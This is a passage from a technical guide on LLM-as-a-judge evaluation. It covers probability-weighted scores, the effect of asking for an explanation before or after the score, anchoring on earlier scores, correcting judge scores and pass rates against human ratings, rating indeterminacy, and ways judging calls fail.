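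Repeated sampling estimates the same mean with added noise. In the first example, a single sampled score has a standard deviation of 0.66 levels. The average of ten samples has a standard error of 0.21, and reducing that to 0.1 takes 44 calls. Real judges' scores also vary between samples. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* drew ten ratings per response from each of twelve judges, and even the most consistent judges, such as Selene 70B, gave their most common score for a response only 70–80% of the time.

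The weighted mean also works with a two-level scale. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes and divides by the total probability of the yes and no tokens. The result can rank hundreds of responses, whereas a written verdict only sorts them into yes and no.

Whether 3.6 is a better score than 3 depends on how one measures error. If people gave the first response a 3, 4 or 5 with exactly the judge's probabilities, the average squared error would be 0.44 for a score of 3.6 and 0.80 for a 3. The average absolute error would be 0.6 for both. A 3 would match the human score half the time, while 3.6 never would. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the mean minimises squared error when the judge's probabilities are calibrated to human scores, and that the most likely level gives the best exact agreement. A judge's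 probabilities may not be calibrated in this way. The mean also hides how spread out the probabilities are, since a judge split evenly between 1 and 3 gets the same mean as one certain of a 2.

### What the weighted mean recovers

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the weighted mean and the most likely score. Four judges scored pairs of responses for which the better one was known, and the weighted mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. In some of those comparisons, the judge saw both responses at once. The table covers pointwise scoring from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, with and without a brief explanation before the score. It gives the percentage of pairs in which the better response got the higher score, with ties counting half.

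| Judge | Explanation first, written score | Explanation first, weighted mean | No explanation, written score | No explanation, weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Ties account for almost all of the difference between the weighted mean and the written scores. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its written scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the weighted mean favoured the better response in 72% of those ties. Since a tie already counts as half a point, breaking the ties this way adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points in the gap. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of 7.1 points.

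A longer scale was no substitute for the weighted mean. When Wang and colleagues replaced the nine levels with 99, GPT-4o's written scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. Llama's written scores tied less often, but their accuracy barely changed. The nine-level weighted mean was at least as accurate as the 99-level one for both judges. Its decimals matter, though, because rounding it to the nearest whole number cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 85.2% and Llama's from 79.3% to 75.0%.

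JudgeMoE extends the comparison to newer small models. Its six judges, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, scored summaries, dialogues, translations and other texts on ranges from 1–3 to 1–100. In most runs, the weighted mean had a higher rank correlation with human scores than the written score did. Each of the five ranges was best in at least one of the 30 combinations of judge and dataset.

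JudgeMoE itself is a program that learns how much weight to give each judge on each text. Its rank correlation with human scores depended on what it received from the judges:

| Information from each judge | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Written score only | 0.263 |
| Weighted mean only | 0.310 |
| Both | 0.367 |
| Summaries of the probabilities | 0.378 |

These figures describe a trained combination of six judges, so a single judge may gain more or less. Adding the written score alongside the mean helped at least as much as replacing one with the other, probably because the gap between them shows whether the judge's other likely scores were higher or lower than the one it wrote, as with a written 3 and a mean of 3.6. The last gain, of 0.011, could be due to chance.

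Evidence from training is harder to interpret. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical questions, using scores from GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 as the reward. They weighted the scores by token probability. The trained model scored 0.263 on HealthBench with a five-level reward and 0.254 with a seven-level one. Similar scores in the study have 95% intervals of about 0.02 either side, so the difference is well within the margin of error. The untrained model scored 0.266 on the same 1,000 questions, so neither reward improved its performance on this test. The test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that had learned to write long answers. These scores also measure the trained model's performance, so they can't show which scale brings the judges closer to human ratings. At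 most, they provide no evidence that a weighted score needs more than five levels.

A second result from the same study favors weighted scores, but other changes may explain some of the gain. After a filter removed responses on which the two judges disagreed widely, switching from written to weighted scores raised the trained model's HealthBench score from 0.295 to 0.364. The switch also gave more influence to whichever judge had the narrower spread of probabilities, and it apparently shortened the scale from ten levels to five. Without the filter, training on weighted scores from both judges gave a slightly lower result than training on written scores from either judge alone (0.330 against 0.338 and 0.339).

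### When the weighted mean isn't available

Many commercial models don't return token probabilities. For this reason, Liu, Harrington and colleagues could not compute weighted scores with Gemini, and DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped returning probabilities before they had finished. Other services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a limit of 20, which is enough for a five-level scale but may leave out part of the distribution on a 0–100 scale. Repeated sampling doesn't require token probabilities, but it costs more.

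Scores that span several tokens cause a worse problem, because the program reading them may return a wrong number without raising an error. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B rated the coherence of responses from 0 to 100. The researchers checked the judge's output before using it and found that the judge wrote scores one digit at a time. A program that read only the first token would have read 85 as 8, and every response would have failed the minimum for coherence. The researchers used the full written number instead and accepted that it would usually be round.

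A 1–10 scale has the same problem with any model that writes numbers one digit at a time, since 10 starts with the same token as 1, and a program that reads only the first token counts a 10 as a 1. Liu, Harrington and colleagues used single-digit scales to avoid this. With an open model, a program can instead calculate the probability of each complete score. The probability of 85 is the probability of an 8, times the probability of a 5 after that 8, times the probability that the number ends there. Some models write 85 as one token, which removes the problem. Printing the tokens of a few replies shows whether a model does this.

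### Explaining before or after the score

When a judge writes an explanation before scoring, its probabilities can concentrate on so few scores that they add little information beyond the score itself. On the nine-level scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was about 0.8 of a level without an explanation and 0.3 after one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning. For example, after the judge has written that a response ignores half the question, few scores are consistent with that explanation.

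When a judge writes an explanation before its score, the uncertainty moves from the score to the choice of explanation. Suppose a judge writes a favourable explanation and gives a 5 in half its calls, and writes an unfavourable one and gives a 3 in the other half. Each call puts nearly all the probability on one score, although the average over many calls is 4. Sampling several complete replies would reveal the split. Wang and colleagues used only the most likely explanation each time, so they didn't test whether averaging the scores from sampled replies would beat a weighted mean without explanations.

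Leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases when the score was the weighted mean. The results for written scores were closer. An explanation raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench by 1.1 percentage points and lowered the three small judges' accuracy by 1.7 to 2.6 points.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, found a much larger benefit from explaining first. His judge, an unnamed commercial model released in 2026, rated the quality of 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Over six rounds, he changed the prompt and compared the scores with reference labels.

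| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with backend memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for code with a frontend leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

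Wahi's four rounds of rubric edits didn't improve agreement. In the sixth round, Wahi left the rubric unchanged and moved the explanation ahead of the score. Agreement rose by 9.3 percentage points, or five of the 54 repositories, but from the lowest result of the six rounds. The gain over the original 46.3% was only 5.6 points, or three repositories. Each figure comes from a single run, although Wahi reports that repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case.

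The labels are a further weakness. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement is with another model. The final prompt had also matched 80% of the labels on a 15-repository subset that Wahi used for tuning. If 12 of its 28 matches came from that subset, it matched only about 41% of the remaining labels.

Wahi's and Wang's results conflict less than they appear to. A language model writes from left to right, so a score written first can't draw on the explanation after it. Wahi's first five rounds therefore resemble the written scores without an explanation in Wang's experiment, and his sixth resembles those with one. GPT-4o also did slightly better after that change. Judging a whole repository probably takes more reasoning than judging a chatbot's reply, so explaining first could help more there. Wahi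 didn't try weighted means, so we can't tell from his rounds whether they would have made a score-first prompt work as well.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that the effect of asking for an explanation depends on the judge and the task. It measured consistency, for example whether a judge's scores favour the same answer as its direct comparisons. Removing the explanation generally reduced consistency on easy items. On hard items, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

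The evidence favours asking for the score alone if the program will use token probabilities, and asking for an explanation before the score if it will use the number written by a strong judge. Neither recommendation is certain enough to adopt without testing it on labelled examples. An explanation also makes the reply longer, which costs more and gives the parser more chances to extract the wrong number.

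### Several qualities in one reply

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the judge generates each score after reading the ones it has already written, which can anchor the later scores to the earlier ones. Stureborg and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rate all four SummEval qualities in one reply. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

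That contrast can't show how much of the effect comes from giving the scores in one reply, because GPT-4 might also have given similar scores in separate calls. A more informative test had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate the same four qualities with coherence in different positions. Kendall's tau between its coherence scores and those of experts was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. Earlier scores seemed to interfere with later ones, but only modestly.

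People also let one impression influence their ratings of separate qualities, which is known as the halo effect. When Sunkavalli had LLM judges rate two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the judges showed less halo than the humans. On the first set, his correlation-based measure of halo had a median of 0.19 for the judges and was 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second, it was 0.37 for the judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. Halo is therefore not a reason to prefer human raters, at least on these essays. In his earlier comparison, the judges had seemed more prone to halo than some of the people, but the judges and people had rated different sets of essays.

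Scoring each criterion in a separate call still prevents one written score from directly influencing another, which is why Rao and Callison-Burch do this by default.

### Earlier scores left in the prompt

The prompt can also include an earlier score, as when a program asks for a revision and sends the old score along with the new version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with eight judges and 20 fixed texts. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Another also presented the text as a revision, with an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it contained no information about the text.

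| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average fell for every judge, although the drop for Llama 3.1 8B could be due to chance. It fell most for two of the strongest judges, so using a stronger model does not prevent the drop.

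The prior score may not act as an anchor that pulls new scores towards itself. On one creative-writing task, the added lines cut the probability that GPT-4.1's score would begin with a 5 from 0.93 to almost zero, and nearly all of that probability moved to 4. The effect was almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, although an anchor of 1.0 should have lowered the new score more. GPT-4.1 may have given lower scores because the prompt mentioned a failed earlier attempt, whatever that attempt had scored. On a summarisation task, by contrast, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. The prompt also added several details at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the prior score.

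On that summarisation task, the added lines lowered GPT-4.1's average score by 0.43 with the normal instructions, and two changes to the prompt did not prevent the drop. The drop was 0.63 when the prompt required step-by-step analysis. It was 0.46 when the prompt told the judge to disregard earlier scores, although that instruction did stop the new score from rising and falling with the old one.

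The warning worked better on a task with categories instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three compliance classes, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt contained a wrong earlier label. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the label. Because the warning's effect varies so much, Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving earlier scores out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows it.

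## Checking and correcting judge scores against human ratings

A judge that scores every response too low can still be useful if someone has measured how low. Usually, people rate a sample of the responses, and their ratings are compared with the judge's scores to derive a rule for estimating human ratings from those scores. Whether the rule helps depends on the kind of error the judge makes.

### Offset, compression and noise

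A constant offset makes every score too high or too low by the same amount. Compression narrows the spread of scores, so weak responses score too high and strong ones too low. For example, GPT-5 avoided the highest and lowest scores when rating clock drawings. Noise varies unpredictably between responses, so the judge gives different scores to two responses that people rate the same.

Suppose people rate four responses 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a 1–10 scale, and four judges score the same responses, each with an average error of one point. The simplest correction is a shift, which subtracts the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ones. A fitted line, $\text{human}\approx a+b\times\text{judge}$, can also spread the scores out. A monotone mapping gives each judge score its own corrected value, but a higher judge score never gets a lower corrected value. The last three columns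 give the average error that remains after each correction.

| Type of error | Judge's scores | After a shift | After a fitted line | After a monotone mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even compression | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset and uneven compression | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Noise | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the corrections helps the noisy judge, because it gave the first two responses the same score and no conversion can separate them. The last column overstates how well monotone mappings work, because with only four responses such a mapping can fit any increasing set of scores perfectly.

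Converting a 1–10 score $s$ to a 1–5 score by arithmetic corrects none of these errors, because the usual formula, $1+4(s-1)/9$, doesn't use human ratings. If a judge gives a 7 to responses that deserve a 5, its error is two ninths of the range. Conversion changes the 7 to 3.67 and the 5 to 2.78, so the error is still two ninths of the range. The scores also remain compressed. If they all fell between 6 and 9 before conversion, they fall between 3.2 and 4.6 afterward.

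Noise makes compression harder to correct. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score rises by only 0.4 for each human point, with noise of 0.4. Multiplying the judge's scores by 2.5 undoes the compression but also raises the noise to 1.0. A least-squares line that predicts human scores from judge scores multiplies them by only 1.25. Its typical error is smaller, at 0.71.

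The least-squares line is therefore better for estimating the human score of a single response, but worse for comparing systems because its corrected scores are still compressed. If a new system's responses are one point better on average, the judge's average rises by 0.4. The least-squares line increases that difference to 0.5, while full stretching recovers the whole point, provided the judge treats the new system's responses the same way.

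### Adding one level to every essay score

Real judges often have both an offset and compression. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch measured both on 258 ELLIPSE essays, which two trained raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits such as grammar. They fitted a line that predicts the judge's score from the human score. A slope of 1 would mean that the judge's score rises by one point for each point the human score rises. The slopes ranged from 0.29 for Jev, when it reported its rounded probability-weighted average score, to 0.44 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Jev reported its most likely score instead, its slope was 0.37.

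Errors in the human labels also flatten the slope. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared one human rater with the other, the slope was only 0.50. But the label is less noisy than a single rating because it averages two. A judge with no more noise than a single rater should therefore have a slope above 0.50. The judges did compress their scores, putting at most 4.2% of them at levels 4 and 5, compared with 36.3% of the human labels.

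Rao and Callison-Burch then added one level to every recorded score, capping the result at 5. The table also includes Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same type as Jev. For both models, the table shows results based on the most likely level.

| Judge | Average offset (levels) | Exact agreement with the label | After adding one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.77 | 29.8% | 59.6% |
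| GPT-5.6 Luna | −1.28 | 14.1% | 46.8% |
| Jev | −1.25 | 13.4% | 50.4% |
| Decider | −0.46 | 47.1% | 45.6% |

Adding one level to the scores of three poor judges, Gemini, Luna and Jev, brought them close to or above the 51.4% rate at which the two human raters agreed with each other. This worked because over 98% of the three judges' errors were scores below the label. The Decider had a smaller offset, so adding a whole level overcorrected it.

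Adding one level did not reduce the compression, and the slopes changed only because of the cap. Jev's offset had been −1.02 levels on the weakest group of essays and −1.63 on the strongest, so the correction made the first group's scores about right but left the second group's 0.6 of a level too low. Jev's average quadratic kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.34, still well below the raters' 0.50.

Some of the offset came from how the researchers rounded the human averages. The two human ratings averaged to a half level in 46.8% of cases, and rounding these up raised the labels by an average of 0.23 of a level. If the researchers had rounded down, the Decider's offset would have been almost zero. Comparing judges with the unrounded human average avoids this problem.

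A correction that improves agreement with human ratings on one dataset can reduce it on another, even when the criterion is the same. LLM judges rated how engaging chatbot replies were, on a three-level scale, in two collections of conversations. On PersonaChat, adding one level to Gemini's scores raised its exact agreement from 23.3% to 80.0%. On Topical-Chat, the same change lowered agreement from 63.4% to 40.8%. In PersonaChat, 63.3% of the labels were at the top level, so much of the gain came from giving more replies the top score. Adding one level to a single human rater's PersonaChat scores also raised that rater's agreement with the others, from 61.1% to 80.0%.

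### How many human ratings each level needs

The most flexible way to calibrate a judge is to take all the responses that it gave a particular score and average their human ratings. With a long scale, few responses share each score. If $n$ rated responses are spread evenly over $K$ levels, and the human ratings within a level have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of each level's average is

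$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n/K}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

The table assumes 200 rated responses and a standard deviation of one point on the human scale.

| Levels | Responses per level | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.71 |

With 200 human ratings and a five-level scale, the 95% interval around the average human rating at each level is about ±0.3 points. With 100 levels it is about ±1.4 points, which is larger than most offsets worth correcting. The 100-level scale would need 4,000 human ratings to match the precision of the five-level scale. A judge may well be able to use 100 levels sensibly, but 200 ratings are too few to confirm that an 83 means something different from an 84.

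Evaluators can keep the long scale and calibrate it in five or ten bands. They can also fit a line relating judge scores to human ratings, which uses all 200 ratings at once. If the judge's scores are evenly spread, the line's standard error is 0.07 in the middle of the scale and 0.14 at the ends, however many levels the scale has. This method assumes the relationship is linear, and the standard errors don't include the error that results if it is curved.

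*Isotonic regression* is a standard way to fit a monotone mapping from judge scores to human ratings. Suppose the average human ratings for judge scores of 6, 7 and 8 are 5.1, 6.4 and 6.0. The averages for 7 and 8 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and, if each score has the same number of ratings, corrects both to 6.2. It often merges score levels with few ratings, so the mapping ends up with about as many distinct values as the data can support.

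In practice, judges rarely use all levels equally often. If 80% of the 200 responses receive the same score on a five-level scale, the other four levels may have only ten responses each, which doubles their standard errors to 0.32. Evaluators can avoid this by selecting 40 responses from each judge score level. They then have to weight the levels by how often the judge uses them when computing any overall average. Evaluators should test any correction on rated responses they did not use to fit it.

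### Correcting a pass rate

Pass rates need a different correction because each verdict has only two values. A judge can make two mistakes: it can fail a good response or pass a bad one. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is now the share of good responses that the judge passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad responses that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge's passes consist of the good responses it recognises and the bad ones it misses:

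$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 62% of responses, the corrected rate is $(0.62+0.8-1)/(0.8+0.9-1)=0.42/0.7$, or 60%. If 600 of 1,000 responses are good, the judge passes 540 of them and 80 of the 400 bad ones. That makes 620 passes, which matches the observed 62%.

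*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction was only two points in the example because the true rate was close to two thirds, where this judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. If the true rate were 90%, the measured rate would be 83%, and if it were 10%, the measured rate would be 27%. As with checklist totals, the judge's errors shrink real gaps. An 80-point gap between two systems with these true rates would be measured as 56 points, and the formula recovers the true gap by dividing by 0.7.

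This divisor, $q_0+q_1-1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad responses equally often. When $J$ is 0.1, the formula multiplies every error in the observed rate by ten, so the corrected figure is of little use.

### Putting an interval around the corrected figure

The judge's sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty with the approximation

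$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses with only a judge verdict, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good responses that people have labelled. (Their published interval adds small adjustments for limited samples.) Suppose the judge in the example graded 1,000 responses, and people labelled 100 bad and 100 good ones. The corrected rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of 8.0 percentage points either side. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would extend only 3.0 points either side of 62%. Grading more responses barely helps, because even with an unlimited number the corrected interval would still be 6.7 points either side.

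Dividing the human labels well between good and bad responses helps. If the same judge graded a system whose true pass rate was 90%, the formula implies that about seven in eight human labels should go to good responses. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, for example ten labels of each type, and use the error rates measured in it to allocate the rest.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the human labels differently. It starts with the average human rating on the labelled responses and then uses the judge to adjust for how the other responses differ from them. One version, PPI++, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests alongside the Rogan–Gladen correction, is

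$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{new}}-\bar s_{\text{labelled}})$$

$\bar y$ is an average human rating, $\bar s$ is an average judge score, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge's scores get. Suppose people give 200 responses an average of 3.4, while the judge gives the same responses an average of 3.9 and another 1,000 that people didn't rate an average of 4.1. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is $3.4+(4.1-3.9)=3.6$. The judge's offset of 0.5 cancels because it affects both judge averages equally. The method chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the estimate's variance, so a noisy judge gets less weight, and a judge whose scores are unrelated to human ratings gets none. The method works for graded scores as well as pass rates, but it corrects only the average, not individual scores.

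The more strongly the judge's scores correlate with the human ratings, the fewer human ratings are needed. With an unlimited supply of judged responses and a correlation of $r$, the variance of the estimate is $1-r^2$ times what it would be with the human ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.8, 200 human ratings combined with the judge's scores would therefore give the same precision as about 556 human ratings alone. But the judges in Sunkavalli's essay study had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56, which would narrow the confidence interval by only 12–17%.

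The methods give noticeably different intervals for the judge with 0.9 sensitivity and 0.8 specificity, using 200 human labels and 1,000 judged responses:

| Method | 95% interval, points either side |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 8.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.2 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than estimating the pass rate from the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to measure the judge's errors and discards their direct evidence about the pass rate. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive general conditions under which prediction-powered methods have strictly smaller variance than this correction in large samples. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more attractive when the human labels come from a different set of responses, since they can't be used to estimate the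 new pass rate directly.

### When the graded system changes

Whether evaluators can measure a judge's errors once and reuse the correction for later systems depends on what changes between systems. Suppose the true pass rate rises from 60% for the old system to 80% for the new one, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge's pass rate rises from 62% to 76%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly returns 80%. Prediction-powered inference with the old human labels and $\lambda=1$ gives $60+(76-62)$, or 74%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains correct under this kind of change.

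The advantage disappears if the judge is worse at detecting one system's mistakes. Suppose system A has a true pass rate of 60% and system B has one of 55%, but B's bad responses are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity on them is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The judge passes 62% of A's responses and 67.5% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% and 67.9%. The correction therefore increases B's apparent lead from 5.5 points to 7.9, although B is actually five points worse.

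Fiedler found the same kind of reversal with real models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. The table shows Youden's $J$ for each judge on each model's answers.

| Subject | Judge | $J$ on Gemma 3's answers | $J$ on Qwen 2.5's answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
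| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

In biology, both judges were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma 3. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a negative difference, with an interval entirely below zero, when the true difference was positive. Uncorrected scores could also reverse the order. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a 4.6-point gap in the other direction.

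Fiedler also simulated comparisons in which one system was truly five points better. When $J$ was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with shared error rates produced more bias than leaving the scores alone, and the 95% intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++, which had human labels for each system, produced intervals with close to the stated 95% coverage. Labels from only one system would not have ensured this coverage.

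Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each system and reporting the difference with its interval. If the interval excludes zero, evaluators should not share the correction. If it includes zero, the difference may still be too large to ignore, as with Mistral Large in mathematics, where the interval reaches −0.25. This check requires human labels for every system, so sharing the correction saves much less labeling than intended. The same check is worthwhile before comparing two systems' averages on the assumption that the judge's offset cancels.

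### When several ratings are reasonable

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that an item may have more than one reasonable rating. A comment can be toxic in one context and harmless in another, or the instructions may define "toxic" too loosely to determine a single rating. Most rating tasks still make people choose one answer, which the paper calls *forced choice*. It proposes asking raters to mark every answer that could reasonably apply. The marked answers form a *response set*.

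Forced choice can make a judge and human raters appear to disagree when their views match. Suppose 40% of people think that only "toxic" is reasonable for a comment, 30% think that only "not toxic" is, and 30% accept both. If the people who accept both choose "not toxic", 60% of the human answers are "not toxic". A judge may have the same distribution of views across repeated calls but choose "toxic" whenever it accepts both, so that 70% of its answers are "toxic". The judge's majority answer then differs from the human one, so the judge is counted as wrong on this comment.

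Collecting more forced-choice ratings can't show which answers a rater considers reasonable (the rater's response set), because different response sets can lead to the same choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of rating, response sets can be recovered only if every combination of reasonable answers has its own option. On a yes-or-no task, adding "maybe" is enough, as long as the instructions say to choose it when both answers are reasonable. A five-level scale has 31 possible combinations, so letting raters mark every level they consider reasonable is more practical than listing each combination.

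Guerdan and colleagues propose two kinds of measure for response sets. Under *coverage*, a judge's answer counts as correct if enough raters included it among their reasonable answers. The other measure is the average squared difference between the share of raters who accept each answer and the share of repeated judge calls that accept it. In the toxicity example, 70% of raters and 70% of judge calls accept "toxic", and 60% of each accept "not toxic", so the squared error is zero.

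They compared the measures by testing which one picked the judge whose decisions would best match human decisions in later use. For instance, a moderator might remove a comment if at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity but ranked seventh under forced choice, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. The final version's example shows a smaller gap, with the best judge, o3-mini, ranking fourth under forced choice.

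These results depend on how much indeterminacy there is. Existing datasets usually contain only forced choices, so researchers have to reconstruct the response sets by assuming how often raters would have accepted another answer. One of Guerdan and colleagues' analyses varied this assumed rate from 0 to 0.4. The table shows how often decisions based on the chosen judge matched human decisions.

| Assumed indeterminacy | Judge chosen by exact agreement | Judge chosen by squared error on response sets |
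|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

The response-set measure picked the better judge at 0.3 and above, but the conventional measure did so at 0.2 and below, by a wide margin. The table therefore strongly supports finding out how many answers raters consider reasonable, and gives weaker support for switching measures without that information. Guerdan and colleagues suggest having people rate about 100 items in both formats. Evaluators can then estimate the relationship between the formats and apply it to the forced-choice ratings they already have.

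Clearer options also reduce the number of human ratings needed. In simulations, one rating per item with an option for every combination of reasonable answers was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without those options. When an item still has more than one reasonable rating, the pass rate depends on how the evaluator resolves it. For example, a comment that 30% of raters could reasonably call toxic passes if the threshold for failing is 50%, but fails if it is 20%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity therefore have to be measured under the same rule as the published pass rate.

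## How judging calls fail and which responses they lose

Calibration can only correct scores that a judge has returned. Some judging calls fail to return a valid score, and each failure lowers coverage, the share of intended judgements that produced a valid score. Losing 1% or 2% of the scores can matter a good deal if the judge fails mainly on the worst responses, but it hardly matters if the losses are spread evenly across responses.

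### Where a call can fail

| Failure | How to detect it | How it passes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Request never completed (timeout, rate limit, rejection) | Error code, or fewer replies than requests | The program reads the error message as a reply |
| Judge refused, or a filter blocked the call | The field that records why the model stopped | The program checks only that the request succeeded |
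| Reply cut off before the score | The same field, or no score where one should be | The program takes a number from the unfinished explanation |
| Verbal grade or range ("high", "7–8") | No single number in the expected place | The program keeps the first number of the range |
| Value off the scale | Comparison with the list of permitted levels | The program accepts any number |
| Valid but empty JSON | A check that the required fields have content | The program checks only that the JSON is valid |

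Failures that record a wrong score are worse than those that record no score, because every response still appears to have a valid score. For example, a search pattern that tries single digits first can read a 10 as a 1, and so can a program that reads only the first token.

A failed request can still produce a score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which this happened to a model being tested on SecEval, a set of cybersecurity questions. SecEval allowed five tokens per answer, but the Azure service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Azure rejected all 2,189 requests, and the scoring program treated the error messages as answers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%, and only because letters in some of the messages happened to match the right option. With a 16-token limit, it scored 81.4%. A program that extracts scores from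 a judge's responses could make the same mistake, for example by reading "retry after 5 seconds" as a score of 5.

### Words, ranges and cut-off replies

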